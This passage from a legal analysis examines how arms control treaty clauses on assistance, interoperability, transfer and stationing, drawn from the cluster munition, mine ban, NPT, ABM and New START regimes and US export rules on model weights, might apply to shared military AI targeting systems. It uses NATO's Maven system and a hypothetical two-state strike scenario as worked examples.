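Ireland's 2008 act, which is worded similarly to the British one, also excludes acts done in planning or conducting operations with non-parties. In a later note, which the ICRC quotes, Ireland explained that the exclusion protects people whose help was unintended or only remotely connected to the forbidden act, and was not meant to enable assistance. Under New Zealand's narrower wording, a member of its armed forces commits no offence "merely" by engaging in operations with a non-party.

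Suppose an officer in a joint headquarters drafts the target list for an ally's cluster munition strike. A Canadian officer would probably be safe from conviction, and a British one could probably plead the defence. An Irish officer could rely on the words of the act but not on the government's account of its purpose, and a New Zealand officer would risk conviction. An officer's defence under national law would not settle whether the state had complied with the convention, because national law cannot change a treaty obligation.

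The ICRC objected to broad exceptions in 2012 without naming any country. In its view, the convention does not allow a party's forces to transport cluster munitions, train others to use them, order their use or specifically ask for it. The ICRC makes no exception for requests that leave the final choice to the ally. It distinguishes between ordering an attack and passing on an order in a chain of command, which matters to staff officers who relay other people's decisions. The ICRC admits that it has no deep knowledge of how decisions are made in multinational operations.

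### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has an almost identical assistance clause but no interoperability clause. During its negotiation, some states raised the same worry about joint operations and proposed amendments, which the others rejected. Individual governments then stated what they understood "assist" to mean.

Canada's chief of defence staff instructed his forces in 1998 not to request the use of mines by others "even indirectly". Sweden said in 2001 that taking part in a joint operation with a non-party should not automatically count as encouragement. In 2003 the UK listed unacceptable activities, including planning the use of mines with others, training others to use them, providing transport or security for mines, and agreeing to operational plans that permit their use. Stuart Maslen, who wrote a commentary on the treaty, derived a test from such practice. A party's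 action counts as assistance only if it has a specific connection to a particular forbidden act. A party may therefore supply an army that sometimes lays mines, but not an operation to lay them. Treating a soldier injured while laying a mine is not assistance, because the treatment does not contribute to laying it.

The UK and Canada have since taken a much looser position on cluster munitions than on mines, although the treaty wording is nearly the same. Canada's cluster munitions act allows an express request that the 1998 order on mines would have prohibited. The cluster convention omits the phrase "in any way" from its assistance clause, but those three words probably don't explain such a large difference. Article 21, the convention's interoperability clause, is the more likely explanation, so such a clause can loosen an assistance clause considerably, whatever its supporters intended.

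Coalitions survived the stricter arrangement. Corsi and Rogers cite American military lawyers who warned that the mine treaty could affect allies' refuelling, transport and mission planning, and who wrote guidelines in advance for special forces operating with British and Australian units in Iraq. This is encouraging, but American forces hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, so allies seldom had to refuse anything. If an ally used an autonomous targeting system every hour, its partners would have to apply the clause far more often.

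### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO members already share AI software that helps to choose targets. The alliance's procurement agency, NCIA, bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months from when the requirements were set out. Maven combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture for commanders, and the agency lists targeting, intelligence, planning and faster decision-making among its uses. These descriptions do not suggest that Maven carries out attacks itself.

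Maven's users are the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. By March 2026 the system was working at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and the joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and Norfolk in the United States was due to follow in April or May (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*). It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the US Army colonel in charge said it may now run on classified networks "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Two US Army officers lead the eight-person team behind it, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

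Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that American commands around the world were already heavy users of Maven when NATO bought it. A multinational NATO headquarters and the forces of the alliance's largest non-endorsing member, the United States, therefore run closely related software.

Members disagree about buying such software for their own forces. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed a contract for Maven. The UK, Sweden and the Netherlands have also chosen Palantir products, while France and Germany are sceptical, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish account of reporting in The Times. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled Maven out in April 2026 because he did not want a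 private company's staff to have access to national military databases.

The same allies split differently on the AI declarations. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, France and Germany endorsed the 2026 REAIM document, though France and Germany declined the software. Poland bought the software but didn't endorse the document. This creates no legal problem today because the document isn't binding. But if the 24 NATO members that endorsed it joined a treaty like the example treaty, each would have to decide what its officers may put into a system whose output the other eight members can use.

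Each would also have to know who controls the system. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters in October that neither the company nor the US government can switch Maven off remotely, and that customers keep full operational control. Antipov (2026) points out in *Паника в штабах НАТО*, a Russian summary of the interview, that Reuters cited no independent technical check of this. Even if Mosley is right, the customer is NATO as a whole, and no single member has exclusive control of the shared system.

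### A strike in three steps

Suppose Pelland and Nerland run a system of this kind, and Nerland has connected attack drones to it. A captain in Pelland's army streams video from a surveillance drone and marks eight people unloading a lorry near a bridge. The shared software combines her video with radar data and intercepted phone signals from both countries, then ranks the group fourth on a list of sixty targets. One of Nerland's drones attacks the highest-ranked target within its range without anyone approving the strike.

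| Step | Who chose? | Who requested? | Who had exclusive control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelland's captain marks the group | She chose to share the video, but chose no weapon | Nobody | Pelland, over its video |
| The software ranks the group fourth | Staff from both countries chose the ranking rules; nobody chose this group | Nobody, unless the list itself counts as a request | Nobody |
| Nerland's drone attacks | Nerland chose the drone and chose to do without approval | Nobody | Nerland, over its drone |

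The example treaty has an assistance clause but no interoperability clause, so it works like the Mine Ban Treaty. Under Maslen's test, Pelland has assisted an unapproved attack if the captain's marking has a specific connection with it. The marking has that connection if she knows that entries on the list go straight to Nerland's drones. But if thirty units use the list for many purposes, and Nerland connected its drones last night without telling anyone, Pelland has a good defence until it finds out.

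Adding a copy of article 21 would not change that result on the strict reading. Human Rights Watch lists identifying targets among the acts that the permissive reading would wrongly allow. On the permissive reading, Pelland probably does not breach the assistance clause, because it neither used the drone itself nor expressly requested its use. Pelland would still have a duty to discourage Nerland, and contributing to the list every day would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

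The exclusive control test also works badly with shared software, so the fourth item of article 21(4) would forbid almost nothing if negotiators copied it into an AI treaty. Suppose Pelland's infantry is under fire and presses a button to request a strike, and the software assigns the nearest weapon, which is one of Nerland's drones. The infantry requested a strike but didn't choose the weapon. Even if the screen shows that the unapproved drone is the only weapon in range, and the infantry presses the button anyway, Nerland's settings can still reject the task. No one has exclusive control over the choice of weapon, because the software proposes it and its owner has to accept.

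Pelland may be doing something worse than assisting Nerland, since one could argue that it uses the forbidden weapon itself. The example treaty forbids using an AI system that selects and attacks people without human approval. Here the shared software selects the targets and Nerland's drone attacks them, so if the two together are the system, Pelland is operating half of it. With a cluster munition, which is a single object, one can usually say which army fired it. Article 21 would not help Pelland, because its permission for joint operations never covers a party's own use. Pelland could reply that the software only makes a list, and that the drone selects when it takes an entry. This seems right if the drone has real criteria of its own, but it is less convincing if the drone simply attacks whatever is at the top.

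On the other hand, Pelland could supply the human approval that the system lacks, whereas no party had a similar remedy for cluster munitions. If one of its officers had to approve each strike by Nerland's drone, the system would no longer attack without human approval, which is what the treaty prohibits. The treaty doesn't specify whose approval is needed. The officer would have to approve the attack itself, though, and the captain who marks eight people in a video has only said where they are. An officer who approves the attack also takes on the duty under the law of armed conflict to check that the people targeted are a lawful target, and she needs enough time and information to do so.

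Cutting off all of Pelland's data could make matters worse, since some of it prevents attacks. If Pelland tells the system where the hospitals are, Nerland's drones will hit fewer of them. This information is like the medical care in the mine example. It doesn't contribute to any forbidden strike, so a sensible reading of "assist" would exclude it. The difficulty is technical, because Pelland would have to keep its map of hospitals in the system while removing the video that helps find people to attack.

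### National caveats and whether software can enforce them

Armies already have a tool for this kind of disagreement, the national caveat, which is a limit a state places on what its own forces may do in a coalition. A caveat may concern places, types of mission, weapons or targets, and it does not bind the state's allies.

During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO policy allowed members to refuse to carry out or support bombing missions they considered unlawful. In Iraq in 2003, coalition members could show a "red card" against a proposed target, even if their own forces were only supporting the strike. Michael Kelly, a former Australian military lawyer cited by Corsi and Rogers, recalled that the United States generally accepted these decisions. British forces refuse to transport riot control agents such as tear gas for American operations, or to take part in operations that use them, because the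 two governments interpret the Chemical Weapons Convention differently.

The red card worked because somebody could look at a target before the strike. In the example, the drone may attack a few seconds after the captain marks the target, too soon for a lawyer in another building to object. Pelland would have to write its objection in advance, as a rule that the software applies.

Software can enforce some caveats quite easily. Pelland could label its video so that it reaches Nerland's air defence units but not Nerland's attack drones. It could also block requests for strikes outside a certain area, or remove Nerland's drones from the weapons that Pelland's infantry can request. These are ordinary access controls, and Pelland can test them before an operation.

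A caveat on derived data is harder to enforce. The software's ranking mixes Pelland's video with other sources, and if the ranking doesn't keep the video's label, the caveat is lost. If everything that Pelland's data influenced keeps the label, Nerland may lose most of the list. Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, seemed to have a related problem in mind when he told Janes that NATO must be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out" of Maven. NATO's announcement of the purchase doesn't mention national caveats. The alliance's assistant secretary general for digital matters speaks only generally in NATO (2026) about sharing data while respecting national sovereignty.

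Software also has trouble enforcing a caveat that depends on what a person did. If the caveat is "Use our data only for strikes that a human has approved," the software can detect only that somebody pressed a button. An officer who confirms two hundred targets in ten minutes leaves the same records as a careful one, apart from the timing. Pelland could require a minimum interval between approvals, but an officer can wait twenty seconds without looking at anything.

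*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious arrangement. Each state would register its military AI systems, and a machine-readable contract between two national systems would record both states' caveats. Before either system acted, a software gate would check the act against the same version of the contract, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. The gate could run on hardware in the weapon, so it would still work if an enemy jammed the data link. The system would record any breach against the responsible state.

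This would restore some of what the red card provided, at machine speed. But it is only a design, and its application to lethal autonomous weapons is left to a later paper. The worked military example is a fictional search and rescue drone that one state flies without an ally.

The design also depends on Nerland, which would have to install a gate on its drones that blocks strikes its own law permits. A state that stayed out of the treaty to keep that freedom has little reason to agree, unless it needs Pelland's data badly enough. Without Nerland's agreement, Pelland can enforce its caveats only on what it sends and requests. It would have to rely on Nerland's word that nobody passes the video on to the drones.

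## What counts as transferring an AI system

While Pelland and Nerland share software in a joint headquarters, Pelland can at least label its data or stop sending it. It loses that control if it gives Nerland a model to keep. The example treaty's second line forbids parties from transferring a system that attacks people without human approval, but a file of weights can't attack anyone by itself. Whether a transfer clause covers such a file depends on how its drafters described the forbidden item, and drafters have described it in quite different ways.

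### Four transfer clauses

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and a protocol to the CCW bans lasers built to blind people. The other two treaties were bilateral, so their transfer clauses dealt entirely with non-parties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and New START limited the American and Russian missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons.

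| Treaty | What a party may not pass on | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them | "any recipient whatsoever" | In force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | ABM systems, their components, and designs specially prepared for building them | Other states | Ended 13 June 2002 |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995 | Lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | Any state or non-state entity | In force |
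| New START, 2010 | Strategic offensive arms subject to the treaty | Third parties, except under existing cooperation | Ended 5 February 2026 |

The NPT has the widest wording on recipients. Article I, in the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) copy of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, makes no exception for friendly states. The United States may not give a nuclear warhead to a non-party, an alliance or a company, or even to Britain, which has its own.

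The same article's assistance clause is narrower, because it forbids only helping non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IX counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The ban therefore covers help to India and Pakistan, which tested later and never joined the treaty, but not to Britain. The United States may help Britain design a warhead, even though it may not transfer one to Britain.

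Article I also covers transferring control of a weapon without the weapon itself. A government could breach it by letting an ally decide when to use a bomb that stays on the government's own base. The dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing is largely about who controls the weapons and when.

The ABM Treaty dealt with the parts of a weapon in more detail. Article IX, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, barred both sides from transferring ABM systems or their components to other states, or deploying them outside their own territory. The components were interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, including any under construction or in storage. The two delegations also initialled a list of shared understandings, which the Federation's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces.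 Statement G extends article IX to blueprints and "technical descriptions" "specially worked out" for building an ABM system or one of its parts, so it did not cover ordinary radar science. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice, according to NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), by contrast, covers only finished weapons, and only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness as a combat function. Article 3 excludes lasers that blind people incidentally, for example while disabling an enemy's optical equipment. The protocol doesn't forbid parties to build or keep blinding lasers. It took effect on 30 July 1998, and a United Nations treaty record lists 109 parties. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol has no provisions for checking compliance.

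### The Trident exemption

In April 1972 the American delegation said that article IX of the ABM Treaty set no precedent for offensive weapons, whose transfer was "a far more complex issue". The most obvious complication was Britain, which puts its own warheads on missiles it buys from the United States. The NPT permits this, because a missile without a warhead is neither a nuclear weapon nor an explosive device. But a treaty that limited the missiles themselves would need a provision covering the sales.

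According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, article XIII of New START forbids the parties to transfer strategic offensive arms to third parties. It exempts "any patterns of cooperation, including obligations" that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed.

The treaty doesn't define a pattern of cooperation. The United States had explained the idea on 29 July 1991, at the last plenary meeting of the talks on START, an earlier treaty. It said the existing pattern was its long-standing help in maintaining and modernising Britain's nuclear deterrent, which by then included the sale of Trident II missiles. Russia acknowledged the arrangement during the New START negotiations. In the American view, the exemption covered whatever weapons Britain needed to maintain an independent deterrent. The United States could therefore presumably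 have sold Britain a successor to Trident that had not yet been designed when the treaty was signed, although under article XIII any ambiguity went to a joint commission.

This was a reasonable concession to reach an agreement. Washington would hardly have abandoned Britain's deterrent for the sake of New START, and Moscow knew it was accepting one small force whose missiles change about once in a generation.

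A state that already supplies AI to an outsider would want a similar exemption, which could be broad enough to leave the rule with little effect. Suppose the example treaty exempted existing patterns of cooperation, and Pelland had been supplying Nerland's targeting software for years. Pelland could describe the pattern as "maintaining Nerland's ability to find targets". That description would cover next month's model, and perhaps an update that removes the approval step. An exemption that named the software version and had an end date would weaken the rule less.

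Article XIII also barred each party from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty, as article X of the ABM Treaty had done, and this rule is worth copying. Under it, Pelland couldn't sign a new agreement promising Nerland ten more years of forbidden updates and then argue that it had to keep its promise.

New START took effect in February 2011, and the parties extended it for five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). In February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation (NTI, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). Article XIV allowed an extension of no more than five years, so the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, along with the ban and the exemption from it.

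### The file, control of it, and the knowledge behind it

Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy and sends them back for servicing. Model weights can't be returned in this way. If Pelland sends Nerland a file of weights, Pelland keeps the original and Nerland has a copy that works just as well. Nerland can delete its copy on request, but Pelland can't confirm that it was the only one. An AI treaty should therefore count giving someone a copy as a transfer, even though the supplier loses nothing. None of the four treaties needed such a provision for missiles or lasers.

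Pelland can also transfer control without sending any file. Suppose the model stays on a server in Pelland, but Nerland's officers receive administrator rights, with which they can change the target types and switch off the approval step. They now control the system as fully as if they owned the machine. The NPT's wording fits this case well, because it lists control separately from the weapon. The ABM Treaty and the laser protocol would miss it. (If Nerland can only submit images and read the answers, on Pelland's terms, this is access and not a transfer.)

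Pelland might instead share know-how, withholding the model but sending the training recipe, the notes on failed experiments and two engineers for six months. Statement G would probably cover the recipe if Pelland prepared it for this weapon, but the engineers' general experience is harder to fit under "technical descriptions". The NPT's ban on assisting manufacture "in any way" covers both, provided the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

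Weights are hard to classify because they can be copied like a blueprint but work like a component. For a transfer rule, they are more like a component, because a recipient needs only a suitable chip and some ordinary code to run them, whereas someone who steals a radar blueprint still has to build the radar.

The ABM Treaty offers a useful test for components that also have innocent uses. A radar counted as an ABM radar if a party had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation said in April 1972 that, for example, a launcher would count as tested in an ABM mode once it had launched an ABM interceptor, and a missile would count once it had flown against a target whose trajectory resembled a strategic missile's. The United States excluded radars used for range safety or instrumentation, and tests from before the treaty's signature.

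An AI treaty could similarly cover weights developed for a weapon that attacks people without approval, or tested in such a weapon against dummies. A general-purpose image model would stay outside the treaty until such a test, however capable it was. I suspect that, of the old definitions, this one suits AI best, but it has two weaknesses. Satellites could watch missile tests, whereas they can't see software being tested in a simulator. The test that matters may also happen after delivery, on the recipient's own range.

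### Classification 4E091

The most detailed legal attempt to list model weights as a controlled item came on 13 January 2025, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" under classification number 4E091. Closed-weight models are those whose developers haven't published the weights, and dual-use models have both civilian and military uses.

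The test was the amount of computation used in training. According to a legal summary (Mondaq, 2025), the threshold was 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and later fine-tuning counted towards the total. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold.

The number of operations used in training is a rough measure of how capable a model is, but a poor guide to whether it belongs in a weapon. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text or image. Training the phone-sized model, with its seven billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/160 of the threshold. 4E091 would have allowed an American company to send a model of that size to any army in the world, although other American rules on military technology might have prohibited it.

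Above the threshold, exporters needed a licence for every destination. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would normally approve licences for 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for the rest. Only 12 of the United States' 31 NATO allies were among the 18, so BIS would normally refuse licences for the others, including Poland and Türkiye. An exception allowed companies headquartered in favoured countries to receive weights without a licence, even at some sites outside those countries.

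The rule also dealt with two ways around an ordinary export ban, one of which is to train the model abroad, as Sarn's subsidiary did in Nerland. 4E091 covered foreign-made weights if the developer had trained them on certain chips or other equipment subject to American export rules. If Pelland made the chips and had a rule like this, it could have required the subsidiary to get a licence.

The other is to alter the file and call the result a new product. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, covered foreign-made weights included any that someone had further trained or modified. Wiley Rein gives the example of quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller chip, as an engineer would do to put it on a drone.

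A transfer within the United States could also cause concern. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS warned American cloud companies about customers that were US subsidiaries of foreign firms. Such a customer might ask the cloud company to train an advanced model, receive the weights in the United States and then pass them to its parent. The classification mainly covered the weights, and according to Mondaq it didn't necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it.

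BIS didn't control published weights. It also didn't control a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, even if it exceeded 10^26, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards".

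The last exclusion covered closed models derived from published ones, up to a limit on added training. Legal summaries disagree about that limit. Mondaq puts it at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. The National Law Review puts it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training used for the most advanced open-weight model. The difference hardly matters for weapons, because retraining the seven-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of labelled images would take about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the lower figure. An army could therefore download a published model, turn it into a private targeting model and remain far below the limit.

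These controls were never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). A new rule formally removed 4E091, along with its extension to foreign-made weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The text of the new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule's controls cover advanced chips and the data centres that use them.

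### Publication as a transfer to everyone

Suppose Pelland adopts a copy of 4E091 and refuses Sarn a licence to send a model to Nerland. Sarn then posts the weights on a public website. Nerland downloads them, and any other non-party or armed group can do the same. Sarn has broken no export rule, because published weights are exempt.

The exemption was deliberate. American export rules generally exempt published software and technology, for good reasons. Once anyone can download a model, refusing a customer a licence for it, or for a weaker closed model, achieves nothing. Publication also lets researchers outside the large companies examine and improve a model, and it would be hard to draw a line between a scientific paper with code and a controlled model. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish would also raise free-speech objections. Even the NPT, which is strict about weapons,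 commits its parties to facilitating "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

I find it less persuasive to argue that publication isn't really help for an ally because, unlike an arms shipment, a published model is also available to Nerland's enemies. A model is most useful to whoever has the drones and chips to run it.

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made 4E091 "largely symbolic". Open-weight model families such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen automatically qualified as published. The floating threshold strengthens this objection, because each more advanced open-weight release would have freed all the closed models below it from control. As ArentFox Schiff describes the exclusion, the publisher did not have to be American, so a foreign laboratory could have loosened American controls by publishing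 the weights of a more advanced model.

The case for the exemption also confuses sending a file that is already public with publishing it for the first time. If a file is already public, sending it to Nerland changes very little, and a licence requirement would be pointless. But before the first publication the developer may have the only copy, so refusing a licence would still make a difference. Nobody can recall the file afterwards. The futility argument therefore supports exempting only models that are already published. Exempting the decision to publish needs some other defence, such as the value of open research, which seems strong for a general-purpose model but weak for weights that an army has tuned to find people.

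None of the four transfer clauses contains an exception for publication. If the United States had put ABM blueprints in a public library in 1975, it could hardly have denied providing them to other states. The exemption for published material comes from export control, which mostly governs whether a particular customer may have a particular item. A party to an AI treaty couldn't assume that the treaty included this exemption. It could still argue that "transfer" implies an identifiable recipient, and the treaty would be clearer if it settled the point.

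### The test case

Pelland gives Nerland the weights of an image model but no weapon. Nerland's engineers put the model on an attack drone and leave out the approval step. The earlier test of the assistance clause was based on the assumption that a model alone isn't "such a system". This seems right on the example treaty's wording, because the second line covers a system that selects and attacks people, and Pelland supplied a model that labels pictures.

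Under other wording, the answer depends on which model is supplied. Suppose Pelland supplies either an ordinary image model or one it trained to find people carrying rifles and tested without approval on a drone that fired at dummies.

| If the transfer clause followed | Ordinary image model | Model developed and tested for the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| NPT: the weapon, or control over it | Not covered | Not covered |
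| ABM Treaty: components and special designs too | Not covered | Covered |
| Laser protocol: a specifically designed weapon | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| New START: listed arms, with existing cooperation exempt | Not covered | Covered only if the list includes weights and no exemption applies |
| 4E091: closed weights above a computing threshold | Covered if large enough | Covered if large enough |

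The first row covers only the NPT's ban on transfer. The treaty's separate ban on assisting manufacture would fit this case better, because Pelland has plainly helped Nerland make the drone.

The example treaty has an assistance clause too, but it doesn't by itself cover help with building such systems, because the treaty forbids its parties to use or transfer them but not to build them. If Pelland knows that Nerland will send the drones on unapproved strikes, helping to build them is also helping with that use, so Pelland is in breach. But if Nerland intends only to keep a thousand of them in a warehouse as a deterrent, Pelland can help with every stage of production. Adding "develop, produce or acquire" to the first line would make the clause cover this help as well.

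Suppose Pelland's own defence laboratory publishes the weights instead of sending them to Nerland. The transfer line still doesn't apply, because the file isn't a complete system. The assistance clause also becomes harder to apply. Pelland can guess that some army will misuse the file, but it doesn't know which one or for what attack, so the specific connection that Maslen looks for in the mine treaty is missing. Publishing the weights is therefore legally safer for Pelland than sending them only to Nerland.

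A better second line might forbid parties from transferring such a system, control over it, or weights developed or tested for it to any recipient, including by publication. This would cover both the private delivery and the upload of the specialised model. It would not stop Nerland from downloading an ordinary image model and retraining it on its own pictures of people with rifles. To prevent that, the parties would have to restrict the publication of general-purpose models, even though most of their users have nothing to do with weapons.

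## Stationing a system on another state's territory

A state can station a weapon on an ally's territory without transferring it, as long as the state keeps control of it. The United States has used this argument since the 1960s to justify stationing nuclear bombs in Europe, and Russia now relies on the same practice for its warheads in Belarus. An AI supplier could make the same argument. For example, Pelland might install a targeting system in a data centre in Nerland, keep the key, and claim that it has transferred nothing.

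### How NATO nuclear sharing works

The first American warheads reached Europe in September 1954, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025) recounts that in 1957 the United States began supplying allies with missiles that could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and with kits for converting fighter-bombers. The United States also trained the allies' crews. The warheads stayed in American custody on allied territory.

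That custody was weak at first. In late 1960, members of a US congressional committee toured European bases and found allied fighters on alert with American bombs already attached, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons, which are coded switches inside them. Without the code the arming circuits don't work, so soldiers who overpowered the sentry couldn't set off the bomb. Later versions also disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

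The United States now keeps bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute". The arrangement works roughly as follows:

1. In peacetime the bombs lie in underground vaults on the host's air base. A US Air Force unit looks after them, and the host's forces protect the base around it.
2. The host provides aircraft that can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. Its pilots and ground crews practise with dummy weapons.
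3. Before an attack, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France belongs, would have to approve the mission, and the US president would have to authorise it.
4. American personnel would unlock the bomb and release it to the host's squadron.
5. One of the host's pilots would drop it. The host could still refuse to let the pilot take off.

Either government can therefore stop an attack, but only the American one can make the bomb usable.

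### The argument that nothing changes hands in peacetime

Article I of the NPT forbids the United States to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, and article II forbids the host states to receive either. The NATO states argue that moving a weapon to another country counts as a transfer only if control over it also passes. In peacetime, only the weapon's location changes.

Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, checked this argument against the treaty's wording, its negotiating record and fifty years of later practice. Dictionary definitions of "transfer" support both sides. The word can mean moving something from one place to another, which happens whenever a bomb arrives in Belgium, or handing over possession or control, which doesn't happen while American airmen guard the vault. The treaty's purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't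 help much either, because one would first have to know whether a bomb under American guard in Belgium counts as spread.

The wording came from a 1966 bargain. The Soviet Union wanted above all to stop the multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear force that several countries, including West Germany, would control jointly. Its draft treaty of September 1965 would have barred states without nuclear weapons from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of such weapons, and a resolution it proposed at the UN a month later added their "emplacement". American officials worried that this language would outlaw the existing arrangements too.

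*The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) traces the treaty negotiations through American and NATO archives. In return for the United States giving up the multilateral force, Soviet negotiators at talks in New York in September 1966 dropped wording that would have banned participation, access, placing weapons on allied territory, and sharing information on how to use them. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, also accepted that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. In January 1967, William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the West Germans that whatever the text did not prohibit was permitted, including training on the delivery vehicles as long as they carried no real warheads.

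This is good evidence of what the two superpowers expected, but the evidence about everyone else is weaker. Under the rules for interpreting treaties, a negotiating record counts only if it shows an understanding common to all the negotiators. Hood found no sign that the full negotiating committee ever discussed the American view. The United States published that view eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat said his country had signed without knowing about it.

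India complained at the time that the final text did not address stationing weapons abroad or training foreign troops to use them. In 1968, Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage. These remarks may support NATO's position better than anything Washington and Moscow told each other, because India and Mauritius had no wish to help the alliance and still saw that the text lacked the ban they wanted.

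### Training and wartime release

The critics' best argument is that the arrangement prepares the host's own pilots to deliver nuclear weapons in a war. The host buys aircraft, certifies them to carry the bomb and trains crews for years. Peru pointed out at the 1985 review conference that some nuclear-weapon states had openly declared their intention to hand over control if fighting broke out. If that handover is lawful, the treaty prevents transfers only in peacetime, when nobody wants to use the bomb.

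The United States replied in a document it sent to Moscow on 28 April 1967. It argued that deployment involved no transfer in peacetime, and that the treaty would cease to be "controlling" once the decision had been made to fight a war. It also held that the treaty did not cover joint planning, as long as no weapons or control over them were transferred.

Alberque reports that both sides had agreed in 1966 that the treaty would not govern control of the weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". Hood is more doubtful, and quotes Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, who wrote in April 1968 that the Soviet Union could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations. Katzenbach also recorded that the Americans had warned Moscow of "a very serious problem" if it opposed them officially. Even if Alberque's account of the conversations is accurate, they may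 not have amounted to a legal agreement, let alone one that bound Sweden.

Hood thinks the critics are right that war does not release states from the NPT. The treaty has no clause that suspends it in war. Article X lets a state withdraw when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the state must give three months' notice and explain why. Those requirements would make little sense if the treaty lapsed automatically in the same circumstances. Hood also relies on the 1985 conference's final declaration, which called for strict observance of articles I and II to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Three words in a diplomatic text are weak support, but the argument from article X doesn't depend on them.

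NATO could try a different defence, but it relies on a definition of proliferation that did not make it into the treaty. In the 1960s the British delegate defined proliferation as a state gaining the ability to fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit and concurrent decision" of a nuclear-weapon state. By that definition, a Belgian pilot dropping an American bomb on the American president's authority would not be proliferation. But Article I forbids transferring the weapon as well as control over it, and a bomb under the wing of a Belgian aircraft in flight is plainly in Belgian hands.

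NATO's 2024 claim that all parties had long accepted its arrangements, including Russia until 2015, is too strong. The first review conference, in 1975, did record that every party had faithfully observed articles I and II, at a time when American and Soviet weapons were openly stationed in allied countries. But Morocco questioned such deployments in 1980, Sri Lanka argued in 1985 that they breached both articles, and some parties have objected at nearly every conference since.

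### Belarus and the 2026 review conference

At the 2015 review conference, Russia called NATO's nuclear sharing "a blatant violation" of the treaty, and it repeated the complaint in 2022. On 25 March 2023, President Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Belarusian voters had approved a constitution a year earlier that dropped the old ban on nuclear weapons. Russia began training Belarusian personnel in April 2023. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December that the deliveries were complete.

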